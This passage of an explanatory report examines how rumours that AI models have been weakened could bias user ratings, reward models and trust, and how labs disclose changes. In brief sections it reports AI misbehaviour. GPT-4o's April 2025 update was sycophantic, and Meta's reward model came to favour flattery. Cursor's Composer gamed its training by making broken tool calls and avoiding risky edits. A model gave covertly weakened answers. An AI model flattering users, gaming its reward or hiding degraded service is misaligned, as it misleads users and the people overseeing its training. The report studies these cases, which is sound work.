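A rumor that makes everyone harsher does less harm than the drop from 64% to 38% suggests, because companies often compare versions of a model during the same period. Suppose that a company runs an A/B test of the model above against a new version that gives 920 good answers out of 1,000. With the same rates as before, the share of positive ratings would be:

| | Old version | New version |
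|---|---|---|
| Before the rumor | 64% | 70% |
| After the rumor | 38% | 42% |

The new version wins both times. Its lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 3.9, so the company would need more ratings to be sure of it but would still make the right choice. The company would make the wrong choice if it compared the new version's 42% this month with the old version's 64% last month.

Choices between two answers are better protected. Reward models commonly learn from them with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

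P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here *r* is the score the reward model gives each answer. Only the difference between the scores matters. If a rumor lowers a user's opinion of both answers by the same amount, the difference stays the same, and so does the choice.

This happened on Chatbot Arena, where voters rejected more and more pairs of answers but still preferred the stronger models. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the rise in rejections by using votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month, then subtracting that from each model's results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by keeping an old version of its model unchanged and having users rate it alongside the new ones.

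None of this works if users can tell which version they have. For example, a user of GPT-5.6 Sol who saw a low value for the hidden "juice" setting might rate the answers lower for that reason, which would bias the comparison.

### When the belief attaches to short answers

Random mistakes in ratings do less damage than one might expect, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to average out. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three annotators judged each pair of answers. Meta trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every judgment, including the contradictory ones. On test pairs with a unanimous winner, the first model picked the winner 70.9% of the time and the second 70.6%.

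A bias that many users share doesn't average out. Suppose users think a company is throttling its model and take short answers as a sign of it. They rate long answers as before but become suspicious of short ones. If short answers are just as good as long ones and the rates are the same as in the example above, 64% of ratings on long answers will be positive, compared with 38% on short ones. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score long answers higher than equally good short ones.

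Training can then amplify the bias. Suppose that half of a model's answers are long, and that the reward model scores a long answer higher than an equally good short one 60% of the time. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and the company trains it to imitate the one with the highest score. If each long answer is 1.5 times as likely as each short one to score highest, matching the 60–40 odds, about 58% of the answers will be long after one round of training and 82% after five. Companies usually slow this process with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as Han and colleagues did.

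An A/B test might not catch the problem, because the people in the test may share the belief. If so, they would rate the wordier version higher, and the company would think the training had worked.

Users are sometimes right to distrust short answers, as they would have been with GPT-4's terse answers about prime numbers in June 2023. Reward models can also favor length for other reasons. Chang and colleagues cite research, unrelated to rumors, showing that longer answers often receive higher scores. A company that finds its reward model biased toward long answers therefore can't conclude that suspicious users caused the bias.

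Speed is another visible sign, but users' suspicion of fast answers is less likely to affect the weights. The reward models that Han, Nie and their colleagues describe score the text of a conversation without data on how long the answer took. Such a reward model could learn to mark down fast answers only if their text also differed, for instance by being shorter. Many users may also like fast answers, which could offset other users' suspicion of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster technology to be better, though with AI the opposite is often true.

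### Switching models

Users' suspicion could also affect the router that chooses which model answers them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some users felt GPT-5's router was sending all their questions to cheaper, less capable models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the company continuously trained the router on real signals, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness.

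A user who distrusted the router might have switched to the slower reasoning model before asking something easy. If this trained the router to send similar questions to that model, the user's suspicion would have made ChatGPT slower and more expensive to run, with little gain in quality. Users' complaints about the router and its training on model switches are both documented, but nobody has shown that one affected the other. OpenAI also used correctness as a training signal, which would have limited this effect. It later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and made its fastest and cheapest model their default.

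### Training on reactions at Meta and Cursor

Meta's experience with its AI characters shows how users' reactions can mislead a company even without a rumor. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They found several biases that made these models unsuitable as a direct training target.

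One bias came from the timing of the thumbs-up. When a character asked a clarifying question, users often waited for the final answer before rating, so the model trained on thumbs-up ratings favored wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where phrases like "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to favor flattery.

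The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer. If a user opens with a nerfing rumor, such as by asking whether Meta has ruined the model again, the reward model takes that message as input and might predict a bad rating whatever the character says next. When training compares several answers to the same message, a penalty that applies equally to all of them won't change which one scores highest. But the reward model will have learned less about what makes an answer good.

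The team's worst setback was the twelfth version of the model. One reward model, trained on conversations with users, scored this version's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The model had overfitted the first reward model, so it had learned to give answers that scored well but that people didn't care for. It had also begun to use many more emojis.

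Version 12 shows what can happen when a company trains too hard against a flawed reward model, whatever caused the flaws. It isn't evidence that users' beliefs did any harm, because Meta's main reward model learned from trained annotators with guidelines, and users' reactions played a smaller part. After version 12, Nie and colleagues tried to keep the reward models' preference for a new version below 65%. They used users' reactions only to help choose good answers for the model to imitate.

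Removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough to keep it out of the trained model. In a separate test, the researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. If a bias toward length had already made a model wordy, it might stay wordy by copying its own long answers.

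Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, more directly on user behavior. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a version trained on users' responses to its work made edits that were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. At first, the company threw out examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs model had the opposite bias, against clarifying questions. The direction of the bias depended on how each company had turned reactions into a score.

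Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. A rumor that starts in the morning could in principle affect the model by the evening, if it makes people reject edits they would have kept the day before. Frequent releases also mean that some users who suspect the model has changed since yesterday are right. Each version has to pass a set of tests before release, which should catch a large decline. Whether an edit stays in the code probably depends less on a user's mood than a thumbs-down does, since most people won't delete working code to make a point.

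### GPT-4o in April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy of the April update partly to a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company trains its models with many reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so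 the ratings probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't say how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. The update also included changes to the use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Measuring the effect of the thumbs signal would require training the same update with and without it, as Han and colleagues did with hearts.

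OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and their choices between answers. So if users favored agreeable answers when giving feedback for training, they would tend to favor them again in the test. A bias toward long answers could go undetected in the same way.

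The bias in this case came from what people enjoy, and it would have existed even if every user had trusted OpenAI completely. The update therefore shows that ratings can help push a widely used model in a bad direction, but not that folk theories have ever done so. It also suggests a limit on how much a rumor can change a model through ratings, because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one signal among several, and the model went wrong when the others became too weak to balance them.

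### Are written complaints more reliable?

Written complaints can explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. Researchers disagree about how useful they are for training.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chatbot conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labeled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They also had GPT-4o mini label whole conversations, and it correctly sorted messages into praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time.

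Praise was a poor guide. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised a model for complying with an improper request. The researchers then used complaints to write better answers and trained a model on those answers. The training helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and the method of judging it is at fault. They had two models revise answers that real users had complained about. Without the complaint, the larger model fixed the problem 70% of the time and the smaller one 26%. When the models were given the complaint, these rates rose to 89% and 53%.

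The researchers next looked at cases where only the revision made with the feedback had fixed the problem. A strong AI model, asked to choose between the two revisions, picked the successful one only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some of Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The reward model they used preferred answers written with the help of a complaint over answers written from scratch 19% of the time when the complaint was left out of its input and 48% when it was included.

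Don-Yehiya and colleagues make a good case that AI judges can miss the value of feedback, but their evidence has a weakness, because they also used an AI model to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) on examples with errors that the researchers had planted, and the feedback helped there too. They also kept only the complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question, which were about 48% of the total. Their findings and those of Liu and colleagues could both be right, because they tested whether a complaint helps a model repair an answer, while Liu and colleagues also tested whether it makes a model better at answering other people's questions.

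A specific complaint can help train a model, just as it can help an engineer, but "they've nerfed you" can't, and a filter like the one Don-Yehiya and colleagues used would probably remove it. Rumors may therefore do less harm to written feedback than to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a thumbs-down looks the same whether the user found a fault or only expected one.

### Rating an answer to influence the next one

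Some people rate things to get a result rather than to give an honest opinion. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told participants different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on listening time.

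The researchers also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people behaved differently from the others on almost every measure, which suggests that many were trying to improve what they would receive. In a survey afterward, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms. Some ignored songs or videos they liked so the platform wouldn't show them too many similar ones.

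A chatbot user could do the same. A programmer who thinks the company is throttling the model might give a thumbs-down to a short but adequate answer, hoping to teach the model to be more thorough. The programmer hasn't misjudged the answer, so paying closer attention or being calmer wouldn't make the rating more accurate. Others might give a thumbs-down as a protest. Han and colleagues mention that feedback is occasionally adversarial, and they left such examples in their training data.

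No study has tested strategic rating on chatbots in this way, and the incentive is probably weaker there. On a music service, a like can change what the listener hears next. A thumbs-down in a chatbot is one of a huge number of ratings that might influence a later model, so a single user can expect almost no benefit from it. But many users may think that the chatbot learns directly from them, and that belief could lead them to rate strategically anyway.

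### The links that nobody has measured

For a nerfing rumor to change a model, each of the following would have to happen:

| Step | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The belief spreads | Rahimzadeh and colleagues found more posts about a decline after GPT-5's release | Measured on Reddit, which is a poor sample of users |
| The belief changes ratings | Morabito and colleagues changed people's opinion of a model by changing its description; Cen and colleagues changed how often people rated songs | Measured in experiments, but not with a nerfing rumor or a chatbot's thumbs |
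| Users punish a visible sign, such as a short answer | None | Inferred |
| The reward model learns the bias | Nie and colleagues found that thumbs models favored wordy answers and flattery | Observed at Meta, with causes other than rumors |
| Training changes the model | Han and colleagues increased hearts by 28% | Measured in a live test |

The third step is the weakest. A careful company can correct for most of the effect if suspicious users are harsher about everything, but it may not notice if they are harsher about short answers in particular. A fairly cheap experiment could test whether ordinary users behave this way. Researchers could show people pairs of equally correct answers of different lengths, after telling half the participants that the company has been accused of throttling the model.

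Only a lab could test the whole chain, because outsiders don't have the ratings. The lab could choose a period when many users complained but the model and the service didn't change. It would train one reward model on ratings from just before the complaints and another on ratings from during them, then have both score the same pairs of long and short answers. If the second reward model favored length more, and two reward models from a quiet period didn't differ in this way, that would be good evidence that the complaints had biased it. The lab could then train a model with each reward model and compare the two resulting models.

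## How do labs explain changes, and how does that affect trust?

AI companies know what they have changed and when, so users who suspect a model has gotten worse often check the company's statements first. They may miss an explanation, depending on where the company published it.

| Form | Who sees it | How soon | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release notes | People who go looking | Usually the same day | The date and version, but seldom the effect on quality |
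| Notice inside the program | Anyone using the program who reads it | At the moment of the change | The setting itself, if users can change it back |
| Staff post on X | Followers, and readers of articles that quote it | Hours or days | Little, unless it names a setting or a version |
| Status page | People who suspect an outage | Minutes for an outage, sometimes weeks for poor answers | Dates and affected models, against users' own records |
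| Postmortem | Heavy users and the press | Weeks | Dates, versions and causes, against users' own records |
| Silence | Nobody, until someone finds the change | Possibly never | Only what users can measure themselves |

When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium on March 4, 2026, it listed the change in the release notes and explained it in a dialog box. Two days later, Boris Cherny told people on X how to change the setting. After users complained, Anthropic added a notice at startup and an effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a word users can type to ask for more thinking. Most people stayed on medium. Some probably liked the faster answers and others never noticed, but Anthropic's figures don't separate the two groups. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), people on the Pro plan couldn't change the default in Cowork or the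 desktop app at the time.

Status pages are better at reporting outages than bad answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic's API was recently available 98.95% of the time, against an industry standard of 99.99%. Over a 30-day month, that is about seven and a half hours of downtime instead of four minutes. But availability only measures whether the servers respond, so it wouldn't fall if the answers got worse. Anthropic did use its status page to report quality faults in September 2025, a month after the earliest of them began.

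Postmortems contain more information that users can check than labs' other explanations do, but they arrive late. Anthropic published its report on Claude Code on April 23, 2026, 50 days after lowering the default effort, 28 days after releasing the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and a week after adding the word limits.

When users complained about Codex in autumn 2025, OpenAI published a plan for its investigation a week before it published the results. It also improved the program's feedback command so engineers could trace a bad session to the exact hardware it ran on. According to Tibo, OpenAI was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The findings were untidy, but by announcing a plan first, OpenAI avoided committing to an explanation it might have had to withdraw.

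The clearest case of a lab telling users almost nothing about a change came with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever a safety check sent their request to an older model. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes an exception, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its abilities and risks. When Fable detected work on building cutting-edge AI, it would give a deliberately weakened answer, and the card said that this was "not visible to the user".

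Critics found the paragraph within hours, and Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reproduces the announcement from @ClaudeDevs, an X account Anthropic created that spring to explain its product decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that API developers would also get a reason when the system flagged a request. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but would have preferred that Anthropic drop the restriction.

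Anthropic expected the hidden version to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The damage to trust could spread much further, because any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer now had a documented reason to suspect it was deliberate.

### What a denial rules out

"We never intentionally degrade our models" promises less than it seems to. It doesn't rule out bugs, or deliberate changes that do more harm than the company expected. It also covers only the models, and all three of the Claude Code problems were in other parts of the service.

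In the postmortem, Anthropic accompanies its general denial with much more useful information. It says the API was unaffected and lists the three changes with their dates and the models involved. The denial is a problem when a company makes it without such a list. Nolan reported that by mid-April an Anthropic spokesperson had already said publicly that the company doesn't degrade its models to cope with demand. Users had to wait more than a week after that for the full list of what had gone wrong.

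OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 Sol complaints of July 2026 was similarly ambiguous. Thibault Sottiaux reportedly said that there had been no nerf, while acknowledging that experiments had temporarily lowered the model's reasoning effort. The two statements are consistent if "nerf" means a lasting reduction in what the model can do. But OpenAI had chosen to reduce reasoning on some customers' requests, and many users would call that a nerf even if it was brief.

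An unchanged model can perform very differently under different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, and OpenAI found that turning on two settings tripled scores on the public tasks. One of the settings kept the model's earlier reasoning, which the Claude Code bug had been discarding. Turning both settings off again would cut the score by two-thirds, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it hadn't changed the model. The effect on ordinary programming is probably smaller, since few tasks depend on memory as heavily as a long game does.

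The Fable 5 policy makes Anthropic's April denial harder to rely on. Less than seven weeks after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models, Anthropic released a model with safeguards meant to limit the model's effectiveness on certain requests. This doesn't show that the April statement was false when Anthropic made it, and Anthropic could argue that a safeguard acts on a request without changing the model. But readers who took the statement as a promise about the answers they would get had misunderstood it, and Anthropic had given them little reason to read it more narrowly.

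Broad denials can also look wrong later. According to The Decoder, OpenAI denied in 2023 that it made significant changes to its models after release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it is "continually iterating" on its models, and that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. This disclosure gives readers reason not to assume that a model in ChatGPT stays as it was at launch.

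To answer the complaint, a denial would have to say which parts of the system didn't change, and over what period. For example, a company could say that between March 1 and April 1 it didn't change the weights, the system prompt, the default effort, the context window or the routing for any subscriber outside an experiment on 2% of accounts. Users could test parts of that statement, and the company would have to check its own records before making it.

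### Why labs are slow to explain

Companies have good reasons not to explain a decline on the day users report it. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March, but the first reports looked like normal variation, and neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing.

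An early explanation can also be wrong. Cherny answered Stella Laurenzo's audit by saying that Anthropic had only hidden the model's reasoning. Around that time, the bug was deleting some of that reasoning, but Anthropic hadn't yet worked this out. If Cherny had waited, the answer would have been better, but users would have gone several more weeks without one.

Suppose a company receives ten waves of complaints in a year, and two of them reflect real faults. If it always replies that nothing is wrong, it will be right eight times, but people will remember the two times it was wrong. The reply "We haven't found anything yet" would be true all ten times, but it would satisfy hardly anyone, which may be why staff are tempted to say more.

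These reasons apply much better to the bug than to the lower default effort. Anthropic had lowered the default on purpose, so it knew the date and didn't need to reproduce the change, though it didn't know how much the change would hurt people's work. When complaints began, it could have started every reply by disclosing the new default, giving the command to undo it, and saying that it was still looking for other causes.

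### Reactions to Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's first answers concerned the effort setting. When Axios asked about the online complaints, the company pointed to a March 6 X post in which Cherny said users could change the setting at any time. Cherny also said Anthropic had lowered the default because users complained about how many tokens Claude used, and that it would test a higher default for business customers.

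This was the only explanation available, and it didn't help people who had already changed the setting. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that he had "set effort to max" and that Claude was still sloppy, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes. The bug could have caused some of this, since a higher effort setting would not have restored the deleted reasoning. He may also have had poor results that fortnight by chance.

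Users began to accuse Anthropic of gaslighting them. Muratcan Koylan, who works at Sully.ai, said that the Claude Code team and some of its admirers were gaslighting anyone who raised concerns, and that people made users question the quality of their own work. Nolan wrote that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. This is somewhat harsher than her earlier article supports, since Cherny acknowledged in it two changes that affected how much Claude thought. The gaslighting accusation is fairest for people like Papailiopoulos, who had ruled out the official explanation and had no other until April 23.

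Several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many did, and people who announce a cancellation online are likely to be among the angriest. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion that spring, more than three times its level at the end of 2025. Growth that fast could hide many cancellations, so it isn't evidence that the dispute did no harm.

The postmortem got a mixed reception. One user appreciated it but didn't trust that Anthropic had fixed everything, and said Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, was glad of the effort but called the month's wait "crummy". Another user noticed that Anthropic had admitted the problem on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Anthropic rejected the claim that it hadn't been transparent and said it had documented the causes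 in full. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which the bug had probably been draining.

These reactions come from a handful of people a journalist chose to quote. They suggest that a detailed explanation of what happened earlier can persuade someone without changing their mind about what is happening now.

### Trust that is too low or too high

People can trust a system too much as well as too little. Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's confidence in a system matches how reliable it is. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person could trust it too much by believing the figure is 95%, or too little by believing it is 20%.

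What such a mistake costs depends on what the person does because of it. Suppose that a programmer can do a task by hand in 30 minutes or check a model's answer in 10, and that checking always finds a mistake. If the model is right with probability *p*, then using it and redoing its failures takes an average of

10 + (1 − p) × 30 minutes

This beats working by hand whenever *p* is above 33%. Now suppose that a mistake that nobody catches costs 130 minutes later on. Skipping the check then takes an average of (1 − p) × 130 minutes, which is better than checking only when *p* is above 90%. For a model that is really right 80% of the time, the results are:

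| What the programmer believes | What the programmer does | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right 20% of the time | Works by hand | 30 minutes |
| The model is right 80% of the time | Uses the model and checks | 16 minutes |
| The model is right 95% of the time | Uses the model without checking | 26 minutes |

The numbers are invented, but they show why some mistaken beliefs are harmless. If a programmer hears that the company has weakened the model and lowers their estimate from 80% to 50%, they should still use and check it as before. But if their estimate falls to 20%, they will throw away good work and lose 14 minutes on every task.

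A folk theory can also make users trust a model too much. A programmer who thinks that a secret phrase restores the model's full power may stop checking the answers that follow it. The belief is plausible because some phrases, such as "ultrathink" in Claude Code, do have an effect. But such a phrase only makes the model reason longer, and the answer can still be wrong.

People can also trust an official setting too much. In *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, Dubach describes habitually choosing the highest reasoning effort, assuming that the strongest setting must be the best. Dubach eventually decided that a model can be smarter at the highest setting and still make a person less productive.

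Good communication should lower trust in some cases. When a company switches a request to an older model, a visible notice lets the user know to check the answer more carefully. If the company hides the switch, the user may remain more confident in the answer than they should be.

### What people notice without being told

In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people used facial recognition software to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with either an old model or a much more accurate new one, chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants said whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

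Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 49% of the time. They tended to say it had changed both when it had (57% of cases) and when it hadn't (62%). The task was hard because the photo usually changed from one search to the next, but the number of results was a strong clue. The old model returned 378 results on average and the new one 20, and the screen showed the counts for both searches. Participants relied on their own impression of accuracy instead.

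Believing that the model had changed made little difference to what people did. They scrolled through about two more results, but they didn't make significantly more comparisons or spend more time. This counts against the idea that suspicion always disrupts people's work. However, these participants were doing a short paid task with software they had never used before, and someone whose job depends on Claude Code has more reason to react.

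The researchers then let ten regular users of a Civil War photo site choose between the two models, labeled only "old" and "new". The users preferred the new model for 54 of 100 photos and the old one for 27, and used both for the rest. They also invented conflicting theories about the difference. One person suspected that the new model was reading words written on the photos, and two felt that the old model was slower, although both models took the same time to retrieve results. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that notifying people of a change isn't enough. A release note that says "improved model" would leave users guessing in much the same way.

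### Do notices and apologies restore trust?

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment, which compared ways of responding to an AI's failures. In it, 300 people classified shapes or animals with a simulated AI. Some animals were familiar, like cats, and others obscure, like the markhor. The AI was accurate at first, then made many mistakes, then became accurate again. Just before its accuracy recovered, participants saw an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, a notice that the model had been updated, or nothing.

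The AI was equally accurate for all five groups, but trust recovered most after the update notice, followed by the apology, the promise, no message and the denial. Accuracy alone restored only part of the trust that people had lost.

An update announcement, such as a release note, can restore confidence without helping people recognize when the system is wrong. The update notice raised trust above its starting level, although the AI was simulated and there was no new model, so people were responding to what the message said. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites related research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update that had made it worse.

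In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people decide whether to let a robot make deliveries on its own or steer it themselves. Long explanations were best at rebuilding trust after a failure, but denial was best at preventing its loss. The results may differ from those of Pareek and colleagues because their participants had just seen the AI get familiar animals wrong, so they knew the denial was false. Customers of a hosted model usually can't be sure whether a denial is false, so denials may work better on them. Denial would then help the company keep its customers' trust while making that trust less well calibrated.

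The evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people chose between apologies for a chatbot's mistakes and generally preferred those that explained what had gone wrong. But they preferred sympathetic apologies when the chatbot had made a sexist suggestion, and had no clear preference when it had invented a citation. The study measured which wording people liked, and the chatbot fixed the mistake after apologizing in every scenario. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, found no consensus on whether explanations help. In one experiment it covers, a commitment to change restored trust better than an explanation did.

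In research on robots summarized in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises all lost their effect as failures accumulated, and breaking a promise reduced trust more than a failure after a simpler response. In an experiment described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), no strategy restored trust to its earlier level. The paper also cites a study in which blaming outside factors was the most effective explanation and admitting a lapse of integrity was the least effective, so companies have an incentive to describe a decision as an accident.

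Anthropic has given users some reason for this kind of fatigue. In April it promised to be more open about changes to Claude Code, and in June it apologized for weakening some of Fable 5's answers without telling the people who received them. The April promise covered a different product, so Anthropic didn't strictly break it, but many customers won't make that distinction.

People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Safety Nudges* (2026) put notices about AI's risks in people's chatbots. Participants then judged the answers less correct, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which wasn't statistically significant. In Klesel and Messer's energy-label experiment, people who chose the efficient model rated it lower but prompted it in much the same way as those who chose the other model. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback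 can fail: people's beliefs don't change, they change too little, or they change but people keep relying on the system as before. A survey after a postmortem could miss the third kind of failure.

None of these experiments tested a real company's release notes or postmortem on its paying customers. Most lasted a single session, and the apology came from a machine. A subscriber who has lost a week's work is instead judging a company, and can leave for a competitor.

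*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the trust people express in ordinary discussion. It used an AI model to classify 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. The model labeled 31% as trusting, 26% as distrustful, 1% as both and the rest as neither. Trusting posts modestly outnumbered distrustful ones for most of the period, and distrust peaked around OpenAI's developer conference in late 2023.

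The researchers report that transparency mattered much less to people than whether the AI worked, but their figures on transparency are shaky. In a hand-labeled sample, a majority of annotators saw transparency as a reason for trust in about one in ten trusting posts. The AI models that labeled the full collection found it in nearly half of trusting posts, but they were poor at recognizing it in tests. The study also didn't compare posts from before and after any company's disclosure or apology.

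Its result on the sources of trust is more reliable, because the models were much better at identifying them. In both trusting and distrustful posts, the main reason people gave was their own experience with AI. They mentioned the companies responsible far less often, though more in distrustful posts than in trusting ones. If that holds for power users too, even an excellent postmortem will do little to restore the trust of someone like the Claude Code customer who read Anthropic's, appreciated it, and was still getting bad answers.

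## When do complaints change what labs do?

The size of a protest doesn't determine whether a lab reverses a decision. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and agreed to restore it about a day later, after users objected. When OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, the protest was larger, but the company did not restore it.

### The launch of GPT-5

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes listing eight older models to be removed from the app, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Each account lost them as soon as it received GPT-5, with no notice period. Old chats that had used these models reopened with the nearest equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API.

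OpenAI wanted to get rid of its long menu of models, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a "very confusing mess". *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes the replacement, a router that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. Paying users could still choose the reasoning model, up to a limit.

The router broke on the first day. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of commission for a chunk of the day, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". Willison (2025) reproduces the post, and Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes the same words. A real fault could therefore explain why people found GPT-5 disappointing that Thursday, although Altman didn't say how many answers it affected. Fixing the router didn't satisfy everyone. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning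 AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

Some users thought the router was sending their questions to cheaper models by design. GPT-5 did include cheaper models, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI at first sharply reduced paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests. But Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24% (Willison, 2025). OpenAI would hardly have allowed these increases if it had built the router only to save money.

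Those figures don't settle the matter, because they count how many people used reasoning at all, not how much each person got. Someone who had always picked o3 from the menu could have ended up with less reasoning, while a typical user who had never opened the menu got more. The complaints came mostly from people who had cared which model they used, so the complaints could have been accurate for them but not for other users.

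Inconsistent answers may also have a less sinister explanation. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suspected but couldn't confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, whose answers then contradicted each other.

OpenAI responded quickly. On August 8, Altman promised to double Plus subscribers' GPT-5 limits, let them keep GPT-4o, make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, and show more clearly which model was answering. OpenAI later raised the reasoning allowance to 3,000 messages a week, which it described as temporary. By August 12, GPT-4o was back in the model menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it.

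Free users never got GPT-4o back. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December, OpenAI stopped using a router to automatically send free users' harder questions to a reasoning model. Users had accused the router of pushing them toward cheap models, but after the change, free users got the cheapest model by default.

### What users said they had lost

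People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar uses; 6% did both. More than half fit none of the study's ten categories.

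One user, who ran a creative business, described GPT-4o as a partner and said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another, who had given the chatbot a name, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." To this user, OpenAI had replaced one individual with another, so a higher benchmark score did not address the complaint.

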